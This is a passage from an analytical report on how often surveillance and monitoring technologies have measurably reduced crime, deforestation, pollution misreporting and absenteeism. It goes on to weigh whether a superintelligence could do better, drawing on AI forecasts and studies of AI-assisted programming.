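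Developers have a reason to find a benefit when they test their own products. Stevenson's clearest example, from outside technology, is Multisystemic Therapy, which gives young offenders, their families and friends counselling and practical help. Its creator carried out the first four randomised trials, which all showed large falls in reoffending. When other researchers later pooled 15 trials, the average effect was small, and after they adjusted for publication bias it was close to zero.

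Three cases in the count have some link to a developer: PredPol's Los Angeles trial, the KeyCrime study and the 2026 plate-reader paper. Without them, the share of cases outside cameras that showed a measured benefit falls from 5 of 22 (23%) to 4 of 19 (21%). The change is small because the two forecasting systems, PredPol and KeyCrime, were scored as mixed and so weren't counted as benefits.

In a Chicago study cited in the review of police tools, cameras significantly reduced crime in high-crime areas but had little effect in other areas. A city that first tries cameras in its high-crime areas will get better results there than it can expect elsewhere.

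Rossi, a sociologist who studied how well social programmes work, proposed a bias in the opposite direction. His "Zinc Law" holds that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated, since nobody pays for a study of something that obviously works. This could apply to some technology, as few people would commission a trial of whether a camera helps a shop owner see who is at the back door. The bias seems less likely to explain the poor results for public safety, where sellers themselves advertise evaluations.

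### A stricter rule and a looser one

The strict version leaves out the three developer-linked cases and all eight evaluations of car parks, where operators often added guards, fences or lights. The loose version counts every mixed case as a success and assumes the five untallied camera evaluations succeeded.

| Rule | Cameras | Other technologies | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14 of 63 (22%) | 4 of 19 (21%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
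| Main | 19 of 71 (27%) | 5 of 22 (23%) | 24 of 93 (26%) |
| Loose | 24 of 76 (32%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 38 of 98 (39%) |

Most of the variation in the success rate comes from how the nine mixed cases are counted. Counting them all as successes is too generous for a forecast about safe cities, since in several the number of victims did not fall. Counting none is a little too strict, since Columbia had fewer nonfatal shooting victims and bank robberies in Milan fell relative to other cities.

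A single evaluation can produce an equally wide range of success rates. Alexandrie describes the 2005 study of English camera schemes by Gill and Spriggs, in which recorded crime fell in six of 13 projects. Only two of the falls were statistically significant, and Gill and Spriggs thought that something other than the cameras might explain one of those. The success rate is 46% if every fall counts, 15% if only the significant ones count, and 8% if the doubtful one is also excluded.

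Benefits look rarest when only randomised trials are counted. None of the six trials of technologies other than cameras found a clear benefit. They tested plate-reader patrols in Virginia and Mesa, gunshot sensors in Philadelphia, and crime forecasts in Shreveport, Philadelphia and Los Angeles. These trials were small, though. If each had a 23% chance of detecting a worthwhile benefit, the figure calculated earlier for property crime in Philadelphia, there would be about a one-in-five chance that all six missed it even if every system worked.

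### Is this worse than other attempts to improve society?

Better surveillance technology produced a measured benefit one time in four, and most attempts to change how people behave have a similar success rate.

Rossi gave this pattern its best-known name in a 1987 paper. According to his "Iron Law of Evaluation", the expected effect of any large social programme is zero. His "Stainless Steel Law" adds that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. *Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* describes the laws as an informal and humorous overstatement. Rossi was more critical in *The "Iron Law of Evaluation" Reconsidered* (2003), where he said the laws rested on his impressions from reading evaluations and could not be taken seriously as first stated. By then he knew of many good studies showing that programmes worked, although he still believed that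 most evaluations found little or no effect.

The camera evidence contradicts the Iron Law, because a 13% reduction is not zero. It fits the Stainless Steel Law somewhat better. Welsh and Farrington (2009) pooled an earlier set of studies in *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* and found a 16% reduction, so the estimate shrank as the evidence grew. For hot spots policing, Stevenson cites an average effect of 0.109 in randomised trials, about a third smaller than the 0.171 in quasi-experiments, which are a weaker design. But better methods don't always give smaller estimates, since the randomised trials and natural experiments in Alexandrie's review found larger reductions in streets and subway stations than the pooled average.

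Stevenson uses a survey of fifty years of randomised trials in criminal justice, limited to trials in English that had at least 100 participants and measured offending. The programmes included therapy, job training, drug courts, boot camps and hot spots policing. Of the 122 trials, 29 (24%) found a significant improvement, almost the same rate as for technology. The estimated effect was in the right direction in 77 trials (63%), which she describes as better than a coin flip, but not by much.

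That description slightly understates the programmes' effect, because some of them clearly worked. If none had any effect, the chance of 77 or more of the 122 results showing an improvement, significant or not, would be about 1 in 400, and we would expect about three significant improvements by chance instead of 29.

Stevenson acknowledges that many of the trials were small, but argues that if every programme had a useful effect and each trial had even a 40% chance of detecting it, at least 40% of the trials should have succeeded. But if the chance was 23%, as in the Philadelphia example, a success rate of 24% is about what one would see if every programme worked modestly.

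Her evidence from repeated trials is harder to answer. In Minneapolis, immediate arrest after a domestic violence call led to far fewer repeat incidents over six months, but only one of six later trials elsewhere found a significant benefit. In Hawaii, a programme that punished every probation violation with a short, immediate jail stay greatly reduced drug use, but trials at five other sites found no detectable improvement. Summer jobs for teenagers are one of her few examples of a programme that kept working when other cities tried it. The technology record has hardly any repeated trials, so some of the successes in the count might not be replicated.

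Researchers have tested body-worn cameras unusually often, in at least 30 studies. According to Stevenson, the trials show no clear reduction in officers' use of force or in assaults on officers, although citizens made fewer complaints. The count excludes these cameras because they are meant to change how police and citizens treat each other rather than how much crime a city has. Including them would have lowered the rate.

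#### Replies to Stevenson

In *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, one of a series of replies in the online magazine Vital City, Sherry Glied argues that most new ideas fail in every field. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics study in preclinical research reach the market, and only one in five of those that succeed in the first stage of human trials win approval. She expects social programmes to succeed less often than drugs, because they mostly use old ideas, and earlier generations would already have adopted the ones with large effects.

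Her argument implies that new technology should do better than old ideas, since no earlier generation could have tried gunshot sensors. But the two success rates are about the same. The comparison is rough because the technology count includes studies with weaker designs than randomised trials, though those designs should, if anything, have made the technology look better.

In Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, Aaron Chalfin accepts that most reforms have modest effects but argues that a 5 or 10% improvement is still worth having and that small improvements can compound. Five separate measures that each cut crime by 5% would together cut it by about 23%, provided they didn't prevent the same crimes. This is a good reason not to dismiss a camera scheme for preventing only a tenth of car thefts, but it gives less support for expecting a city to become safe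 within a few years.

Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* points out that Stevenson relies heavily on a 2006 survey and that a newsletter has since listed dozens of trials with positive results. A list of successes can't show how often programmes succeed. The essay is more persuasive when it attributes some of the failed replications to poorly trained staff and heavy caseloads. A programme can work when it is run well and still fail in most of the places that adopt it.

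#### Small trials and large programmes

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) shows how far published results can mislead someone planning a large programme. It studies nudges, which change how a choice is presented without banning anything or changing what it costs, for example by rewording a letter that invites people to claim a benefit. The paper compares nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States.

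In the trials published in journals, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points on average, an increase of about a third. In the government units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, or 8%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals publishing mainly the successes, a problem that small samples made worse. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. The gap suggests that many of the effects reported in journals were never that large. It doesn't measure how much one programme's effect shrinks as the programme grows, because the two sets contained different nudges.

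Gunshot sensors show a similar pattern, with the largest reductions in small areas and no clear reduction across Chicago. Part of the difference may arise because researchers and vendors are more likely to publicise a 46% fall than a 46% rise.

In the 2020 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict how well the government nudges had worked. Most overestimated the effects. Forecasters who worked on nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated, presumably because they had seen how small the effects usually were.

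## Why did some systems work and others not?

Simple multiplication accounts for much of the gap between better technology and measured benefits. A monitoring system prevents harm only if it watches the right places, notices what happens there and prompts someone to act, and only if the action helps:

share of harm prevented = coverage × detection × response × effect of the response

Coverage is the share of the harm that happens where and when the system is running. Detection is the share of incidents within that coverage that the system identifies. Response is the share of detected incidents in which someone acts in time. Effect is the share of those actions that prevent harm.

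Suppose a city has 1,000 robberies a year. Sensors cover the places where 500 of them happen and detect 200. Officers act in time in 40 cases, and in half of those they prevent a robbery, either by interrupting it or by catching someone who would have robbed again. The system therefore prevents 20 robberies a year, or 2% of the total.

| Change | Coverage | Detection | Response | Effect | Harm prevented |
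|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Perfect detection | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Better response | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Perfect detection and better response | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% |

If a company raised its sensors' detection rate from 40% to 100%, it could fairly call that a breakthrough, but the city would prevent only three more robberies in every hundred. Improving the response would help more because response was the weakest factor. No factor can rise above 1, so perfect detection could multiply the number of robberies prevented by at most 2.5 (1 divided by 0.4), while a perfect response could multiply it by 5.

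Even the 5% is generous, because it assumes that officers still act on a fifth of the alerts when the number rises from 200 to 500, which means 100 responses instead of 40. If the police have time for only 40, perfect detection doesn't help. Chicago's officers had a similar problem when gunshot sensors sent them thousands of extra alerts.

The formula also leaves out deterrence, which can work without any response. It would have predicted no effect from Medellín's unwatched cameras, yet crime fell near them. If cameras deterred a tenth of offenders in the places they cover, they would prevent 5% of the robberies in the example, more than detection and response together. But how much offenders fear a camera probably depends on what happens to the people it records. In Newark, the fall in car theft faded after a few years, as it would if thieves had noticed that little happened to them.

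If the model is roughly right, systems in which detection leads directly to a consequence should work better than systems that alert someone busy.

### Speed cameras in New York

A speed camera measures a car's speed, photographs its number plate and triggers a fine for the owner, so no patrol car has to be available to respond. Officers at the roadside catch few speeding drivers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025), so the camera improves both detection and response.

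New York has the largest programme in the United States. According to a City of New York press release, the state legislature allowed cameras in 20 school zones in 2013, let the city add 140 more zones in 2014, and raised the limit to 750 in 2019. The cameras have run day and night since 2022, and NYC DOT, the city's transportation department, counts more than 2,200 of them.

In *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences), Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck (2025) studied about 2,000 speed cameras introduced between 2014 and 2023. Because the cameras went up at different times, they could compare places that already had one with places that did not have one yet, using data on 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets. They found that cameras reduced collisions by 5% a month on average and injuries by 2.5%, and that over the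 first seven months collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16%.

These figures are consistent if the monthly falls compound, since a 5% fall repeated for seven months comes to 30% and a 2.5% fall comes to 16%. Collisions near a camera would then be about 30% lower by the seventh month. But if collisions were 5% below normal in every month, they were also only 5% below normal over the whole seven months. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* describes another study, which tracked more than 1,800 cameras from 2019 to 2021 and found 14% fewer crashes. Traffic fell and then recovered during the pandemic in those years, which makes that figure hard to interpret too, but something near 14% is a safer guess than 30%.

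According to Rutgers University's *STUDY: Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025), speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month, and collisions fell up to about 900 feet (270 metres) from the intersection. The NYU researchers found that violations eventually fell by 75%. The fine is only $50, but it follows nearly every violation, and Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues conclude that effective deterrence does not require harsh penalties. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deterrence after all, though that deterrence depends on the fine being almost certain.

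The researchers acknowledge that they studied one city, that police reports miss some crashes, and that cameras may work differently in school zones than elsewhere. The cameras' effect on the whole city is also limited by their coverage. If the 750 zones contained a third of New York's collisions and cameras prevented 14% of those, the city would have about 5% fewer. Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025) suggests that the cameras could explain a 12% drop in reported crashes, from 88,613 in the first eleven months of 2023 to 77,855 in the same months of 2025. But the city had installed most of its cameras by 2023, so most of the drop probably has other causes.

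### Satellites over the Amazon

Brazil's system worked well for about a decade, even though people had to carry out the response, often by travelling deep into the forest.

Most clearing in the Brazilian Amazon is illegal. Until the early 2000s, officers of Ibama, the federal environmental police, relied on their own intelligence and on tips to a hotline, and often arrived after the loggers had gone. They could fine landholders they identified, but few offenders paid. Losing a tractor was a more effective penalty, but officers could seize or destroy one only if they found it at work. In 2004 the government introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite pictures of the same place on different dates and sends Ibama the location of any newly cleared patch.

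The effect of enforcement on deforestation is hard to measure because officers go where the clearing is, so places with many fines also have a lot of deforestation. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) first compared fines with deforestation directly and found an effect of almost exactly zero. It then used cloud cover as a source of nearly random variation in enforcement, after adjusting for rainfall, temperature and crop prices. The satellite could not see through clouds, so a cloudy municipality produced fewer alerts and received fewer visits, however much clearing was happening there.

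A study of deforestation in the Amazon followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. When cloud cover was ten percentage points higher, officers issued 5.6% fewer fines, and the municipality lost more forest the following year. On average, increasing enforcement by half reduced clearing by 25%. The working-paper version, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, adds that the result does not come from loggers moving to neighbouring areas.

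The economists also simulated what would have happened without the system. Between 2007 and 2016 people cleared 69,500 square kilometres of forest. In the simulation, they would have cleared 279,000 if enforcement had stayed at its level before DETER, and 338,000 if it had stopped altogether. These simulated totals are less reliable than the 25% estimate. The 279,000 figure implies about 28,000 square kilometres a year, roughly the rate of 2004, one of the worst years on record, and it is not obvious that the boom would have lasted another decade. The simulation also attributes the whole rise in enforcement to the satellites, although the government strengthened it in other ways too. The evidence that the system reduced deforestation is still strong.

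The system was designed to protect trees, but it may also have reduced violent deaths. *DETERring more than Deforestation* (Araujo, Possebom and Setti, 2025) used the same variation in cloud cover to study homicide and estimated that enforcement prevented about 1,477 deaths a year, a 15% reduction. Much of the violence in the region comes from disputes over land, so making illegal clearing less profitable leaves less to fight over. The paper's homicide count includes suicides and deaths of undetermined intent because officials in the Amazon often misclassify killings. Even so, the estimated effect on lethal violence is larger than any shown by the studies of gunshot sensors or cameras in this record.

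Araujo and colleagues describe how governments gradually dismantled the enforcement response after 2016, particularly under President Jair Bolsonaro between 2019 and 2022. Climate Policy Initiative's *Brazil Knows What To Do To Fight Deforestation* (2019) warned that a plan to halve the budget for monitoring and enforcement could raise deforestation by about 45%. The satellites kept producing alerts throughout, but annual clearing, which had fallen below 5,000 square kilometres in 2012, reached about 13,000 in 2021. Landowners also had other reasons to clear more forest in those years, including the hope that a friendly government would legalise their claims, so the rise does not measure the effect of weaker enforcement alone. Still, the model predicts a rise when detection stays the same and the response shrinks.

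### Air-quality monitors that officials could not edit

Detection can fail because the people who take the readings don't want to report them. Chinese cities used to send their air-pollution figures to the central government, which judged local officials partly on them. In the 2010s the central government automated the monitors so that it received the readings directly.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after cities changed their monitoring equipment. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of coarse particles (PM10) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Air does not become a third dirtier on the day a city changes its equipment, so the jump must come from the reporting. A chart published by the American Economic Association shows increases in more than 70% of cities, which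 suggests that manipulation was widespread. New instruments could in principle read higher than old ones, but then every city should have seen a similar jump. Greenstone and colleagues found in their working paper that under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities, which fits manipulation better.

Automation made the readings more accurate, which is a capability gain but does not itself clean the air. Residents responded to the better information by searching online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches are a good predictor of purchases. China's air also became much cleaner in the following years, while the government was restricting coal and closing polluting plants. The study cannot show how much the accurate readings helped, though it would be hard to enforce a pollution target with figures that were a quarter too low.

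These results also make the studies of China's smart-city pilots harder to interpret. If a city's air became 20% cleaner while more accurate monitoring raised its readings by 35%, its reported pollution would rise by 8% (0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08). An evaluator using the official figures could conclude that a successful programme had failed or, in another city, credit a programme with an improvement that came from dishonest reporting.

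### When officials undid the monitoring

The Indian health service shows what can happen when the people responsible for the response don't want it.

In the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, village health centres were closed 56% of the time in a 2003 survey, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a randomised trial of a scheme to improve attendance. Seva Mandir, a local charity, gave nurses at randomly chosen centres a tamper-proof date and time stamp, which they had to use on a wall register three times a day. The district health administration promised to cut the pay of any nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, and to suspend her if it happened again. The researchers measured attendance separately through unannounced visits by observers.

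The monitoring worked very well for six months. At centres with a single nurse, 59% of monitored nurses were present on the monitored day, against 30% of unmonitored ones. Over the next eight months, the share present was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, monitored nurses were slightly less likely to be at work than unmonitored ones.

The official records hardly showed the collapse. Recorded absences stayed about the same, while "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly doing other health work, became much more common. Supervisors could have checked these claims, but they accepted them and refused to share their own lists with the researchers. More machines also broke. Some looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall, and nurses told the charity that they would do this. A nurse with a broken machine could avoid monitoring by not meeting the charity's staff to replace it.

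Seva Mandir had already used attendance monitoring in its own schools, where it halved teachers' absences and raised test scores by 0.2 standard deviations. The charity employed those teachers, so it could apply its own rules. In the health centres, it could only pass the records to officials, who faced complaints from nurses and little pressure from patients.

A later trial in Karnataka had more mixed results. In 2010 the state government developed its own system. Staff at primary health centres pressed a thumb on a reader at the start and end of the day, and the data went to a central office by mobile phone. Dhaliwal and Hanna helped the state choose about 140 of 322 centres at random to use it, and reported the results in *The devil is in the details* (2017). Attendance rose by 14.7% overall and by 18% among nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. Doctors were present only 36%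 of the time at the start, and their attendance did not improve.

The state never used the data to deduct leave as it had planned. Supervisors approved most of the doctors' requests for exemptions, and a series of video conferences urging them to be stricter made no difference. The state had reason to be lenient, because doctors could earn more in private practice, many rural posts were already empty, and monitored staff were less satisfied with their jobs. Nurses had fewer alternatives, which probably explains why the threat of monitoring worked on them.

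Even without penalties, the share of babies born weighing less than 2,500 grams fell by 4.6 percentage points, perhaps because nurses spent more time with pregnant women. But families paid more for deliveries, and mothers were about 7% less likely to know which state benefits they were entitled to. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that staff who could no longer skip work may have made up for it in other ways.

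The state dropped its plan to extend the system. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, from the research centre that Dhaliwal helps to run, praises this decision for saving millions of dollars. It also reports that health workers' overall attendance did not increase, which contradicts the 14.7% rise in the published paper. A state that cared mostly about newborns might have kept the system for nurses and stopped monitoring doctors.

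### Face recognition and protest in China

In the Indian trials, the state monitored its own staff, and the staff or their supervisors could block the consequences. When a state monitors protesters, it owns the cameras, runs the software and commands the police, and the people it watches have no say in any step.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether face recognition reduces unrest in China. They collected nearly three million government contracts, and 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database built on news reports. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a face recognition system that covered at least 30 million people. They found that after more unrest in one quarter, local police bought more face recognition in the next. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and later hired fewer officers,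 a larger share of them for desk jobs.

Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a direct comparison would make it seem to cause protests. The economists therefore relied on the weather, which affects whether people gather. They used 18 weather measurements to identify conditions in which unrest was more likely, and found that such weather led to less unrest in places whose police had already bought more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and an increase in face recognition and cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no effect.

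AI bought by other government offices made no difference to unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run places. This supports the idea that police use of the technology mattered. It also fits the model, because a camera that nobody can watch contributes little until software identifies people and the police follow up.

There are reasons to expect surveillance to serve rulers more reliably than residents. The police usually have to find a shooter and prove the case in court to make a street safer, but they can discourage a protest just by making people think that attending is risky. A false alert that leads to a police visit is a failure in a robbery case, but it can still frighten people away from the next demonstration. Rulers also benefit directly, so they have a reason to keep funding the police response.

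The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the argument for it. It consists mainly of one study. The study's simplest result just misses the usual 5% significance threshold, though results adjusted for population meet it. Nearly half of the recorded episodes were threats, such as a threat to boycott, rather than protests or demands. The data also come from the news in a heavily censored country, though Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite one of the densest camera networks in the world.

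Comparing one positive study with the 93 cases in the count is also unreliable. Governments rarely let outsiders test whether repression works, so nobody knows how many such systems failed. The same state's cameras also seem to have served the public, since Ma and colleagues found less crime in cities with denser networks. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that monitoring works when whoever controls the response wants the result. Brazil's government wanted to slow deforestation and used satellites to do it, until a later government lost interest.

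### Other explanations

The four-factor model explains these cases fairly well, but other explanations would also fit a record in which some systems worked and many did not.

Some systems may have failed because the people they watched adapted. The satellite monitoring the Amazon had a resolution of 250 metres, so each point in its picture covered about six hectares, and landholders could avoid attention by clearing smaller patches. Drivers can slow down for a speed camera and speed up afterwards, and some cover their number plates. If adaptation were the main reason for failure, benefits should start large and then fade, as they did for the nurses in Udaipur and for car theft in Newark. But in Chicago, the number of people shot did not fall even when the gunshot sensors were new. Adaptation can explain why some gains did not last, but not why many systems never produced any.

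Evaluators may also have missed real benefits. In the Amazon study, a simple comparison showed no effect, but a better one based on cloud cover showed a large effect. Many evaluations of police equipment used cruder methods than the cloud-based one. Small effects are also hard to detect, and an evaluator would need about 39,000 incidents in the comparison group to have a good chance of finding the 2% effect in the first row of the table above. The New York study had 700,000 collisions, while most cities record at most a few hundred shootings a year. Some of the difference in results between speed cameras and gunshot sensors may therefore come from how often the harm occurs.

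The choice of cases is another reason for caution. The speed cameras and satellites appear here because they link detection closely to a consequence and have good studies behind them, and anyone looking for successes can find some. They do not belong in the base rate, though including them would raise it only from 26% to 27% (26 of 95). Plate-reader patrols also link detection closely to a consequence, because an officer who gets an alert about a stolen car can stop it at once, but the trials in Virginia and Mesa found no fall in car theft. Low coverage could be the reason, since each trial involved only four officers, but it is easy to explain a failed prediction this way after seeing the result. A proper test would estimate all four factors before a city switches a system on and then compare the prediction with what happens.

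Some problems also have causes that surveillance does not address. Speeding is an unusually good target because the camera detects the dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt, and most drivers have a fixed address and want to avoid a fine. A gunshot sensor detects the harm after it has begun, and the quarrel behind the shooting may have started days earlier somewhere else. In Udaipur, patient numbers at the health centres did not rise even in the months when nurses came to work more often, perhaps because villagers had given up on the centres or distrusted the nurses, whom some suspected of wanting to sterilise them. The average homicide rate in Amazon municipalities rose from 33 to 52 per 100,000 people between 2006 and 2016, even though the satellite system was working at its best and may have been saving more than a thousand lives a year.

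## Would a superintelligence do better than this record suggests?

Each system in the record improved one part of a city's work and left the rest to the people who were already doing it. Gunshot sensors detected more gunfire, but the same officers had to drive to it. A superintelligence could take over the other parts as well, which is the main reason to doubt that the record applies to it.

In the earlier example of the four-factor model, perfect detection alone raised the share of robberies prevented only from 2% to 5%. If all four factors rose to 80%, the system would prevent 41% of robberies (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), about twenty times the original share. Hardly any of the evaluated systems improved more than one or two factors, so their success rate of one in four may be weak evidence about a change that improves all four.

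A superintelligence could also work on causes of crime that sensors don't address. It might treat addiction, settle a feud before anyone fires a gun, or draft a better housing law and persuade a council to pass it.

### Factories, special zones and money

Kokotajlo and colleagues reason most carefully about physical production. They model the conversion of factories to robot production on the Second World War, when countries turned car factories into plane and tank factories, but their story has it happening about five times faster than it did then. AIs watch every factory worker through a camera and explain how to install each part, while other copies phone every supplier to track deliveries. As a precedent, the forecasters cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it with "a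 massive grain of salt".

They also estimate how fast a robot economy could copy itself. Tesla's Shanghai plant probably weighs well under a million tons and turns out about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so a factory can produce its own weight in less than a year. This overstates what the factory makes, because it assembles parts that other plants make from steel and lithium supplied by mills and mines. For the economy to copy itself that fast, the whole supply chain would have to grow at the same speed.

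Even so, manufacturing limits don't rule out a large change in cities by the end of 2029. Suppose a city needed one robot for every hundred residents to clean and repair it. The roughly 270 million Americans in urban areas would then need 2.7 million robots. The story projects output of a million robots a month for mid-2028. If cities got a tenth of that output, they would have enough after 27 months, or after about 14 months if output doubled every eight months. Clean cities are the easier half of the forecast, since litter doesn't adapt to the robots and few residents would object to its removal.

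Indian cities lacked the money to run their control centres, but that problem would also go away if the forecast growth arrived. In *AI 2027*, tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, so if the economy doubled every eight months, revenue would nearly triple each year.

The special economic zones are harder to apply to a city. A government can exempt a factory site from the usual rules because few people live there. In a city, many of those rules protect residents, such as a tenant who wants to fight a demolition or a suspect who wants a lawyer. The zones can explain why the story's factories appear so quickly, but they don't show that a place where people live could change as fast.

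### What limits the returns to intelligence?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has an obvious interest in optimism about AI, but his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains one of the more useful lists of what could slow AI down. He defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He then asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force with no planes left gains little from more pilots, and a task can likewise be limited by something other than intelligence.

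He names five such limits, and most of them apply to cities:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build, and communicating with people takes time too.
- Data may be missing. Nobody counted the gunfire in Kansas City before the sensors went up, and no amount of cleverness can recover the number.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict much further ahead than people can now. A quarrel that turns into a shooting may be one of them.
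- Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples of technology that worked but had less effect than it could have include nuclear power and, more surprisingly, elevators.
- Physical laws set the last limit, which matters more for computer chips than for street crime.

Amodei expects intelligence to eventually get around many of these limits. For example, a better laboratory method can replace a slow animal experiment, and a government can redesign its clinical trial system. The equivalent for a city might be a better way to measure violence, or a reform that lets the council approve a useful programme in a month. His forecast covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, longer than the one or two years that a strict reading of *AI 2027* allows.

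Amodei's confidence also varies by subject. He thinks more talented researchers could speed up the key discoveries in biology at least tenfold, but is less sure about economies, where human constraints matter more. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is 20% growth a year, which would double an economy in just under four years, compared with eight months in *AI 2027*. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace and democracy as it favours health, because conflict has two sides and AI can help both.

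Crime also has two sides, so a superintelligence would give the police less of an advantage if thieves had a good AI too than if only the police could use one. Amodei does suggest one way to make streets safer that doesn't depend on policing. He suspects that better treatment of mental illness would ease many other social problems, which is a guess but does identify a cause.

### How fast can institutions change?

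The best-known argument for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually. They distinguish three stages, in which a method is invented, companies build products with it, and people adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage can only move so fast, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

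American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s. Owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The larger benefit came after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, which took a new generation of buildings and managers.

An AI that could redesign the factory on the first day would presumably have saved some of those forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't address that case directly, because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and they say they don't know what comes after the advanced but controllable AI they have in mind. Their 2025 essay therefore disputes the premise of *AI 2027* more than the claim that superintelligence would lead to safe cities.

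Their newer work comes closer to that step. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They call the opposite view, that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, technological determinism, and their example of it links to Amodei's essay. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and spends several pages on what would hold it back.

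Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who name an obstacle and stop there. If clinical trials rather than drug discovery limit new medicines, they want to know how to make trials faster. The same question applies to policing. The surveillance record shows what happened when cities added technology but left their police forces much as they were. A city that also changed how its police worked might do better, but a government has to choose that reform, and few governments in the record did.

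They also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced in their tests. This gap is evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, but not about what it would do afterwards, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at open-ended work too. Some of its work would still be slow to check, though. A computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas a city may need years to find out whether a housing policy reduced violence.

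### What happened when AI sped up programming?

Programming is a good test of how far the effects of a large gain in capability reach, because AI tools spread there early and software requires no physical construction. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

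Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more sets of code changes and wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that other people can use. The economists also found that new apps had multiplied in most of the four large app stores they checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

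They explain the shrinking gain with a production formula in which AI's work and human work each need the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, A is the code that AI helps to write and H is the human work of checking and releasing it. The exponents come from the economists' estimate of how easily one kind of work replaces the other, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. With A and H both at 1, output is 1.

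| Code (A) | Human checking (H) | Finished output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Unlimited code would be only slightly more valuable than ten times as much code, because people still have to check it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck inside companies. Across 718 firms, AI agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

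The last two rows support the other side. If AI could also do the checking, the limit on gains would rise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect this to happen. A superintelligence would by definition be a better reviewer than any person. The programming results are therefore strong evidence about AI that speeds up one stage, but weak evidence about AI that does every stage.

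The app-store result is more awkward for optimists, because the bottleneck there lies outside production. The new apps may have been poor, or people may need time to find and adopt them, and the data can't distinguish the two. If the second explanation is right, better AI would make apps easier to build without giving people more time to use them. The study measures mostly public code and leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger.

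### When AI replaces the driver

In a driverless car, AI replaces the person who acts, whereas most police technology advises someone who may be busy. When the car detects a pedestrian, it brakes without waiting for a dispatcher to work through a queue. Waymo, a sister company of Google, says its robotaxis had 841 fewer injury crashes over about 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

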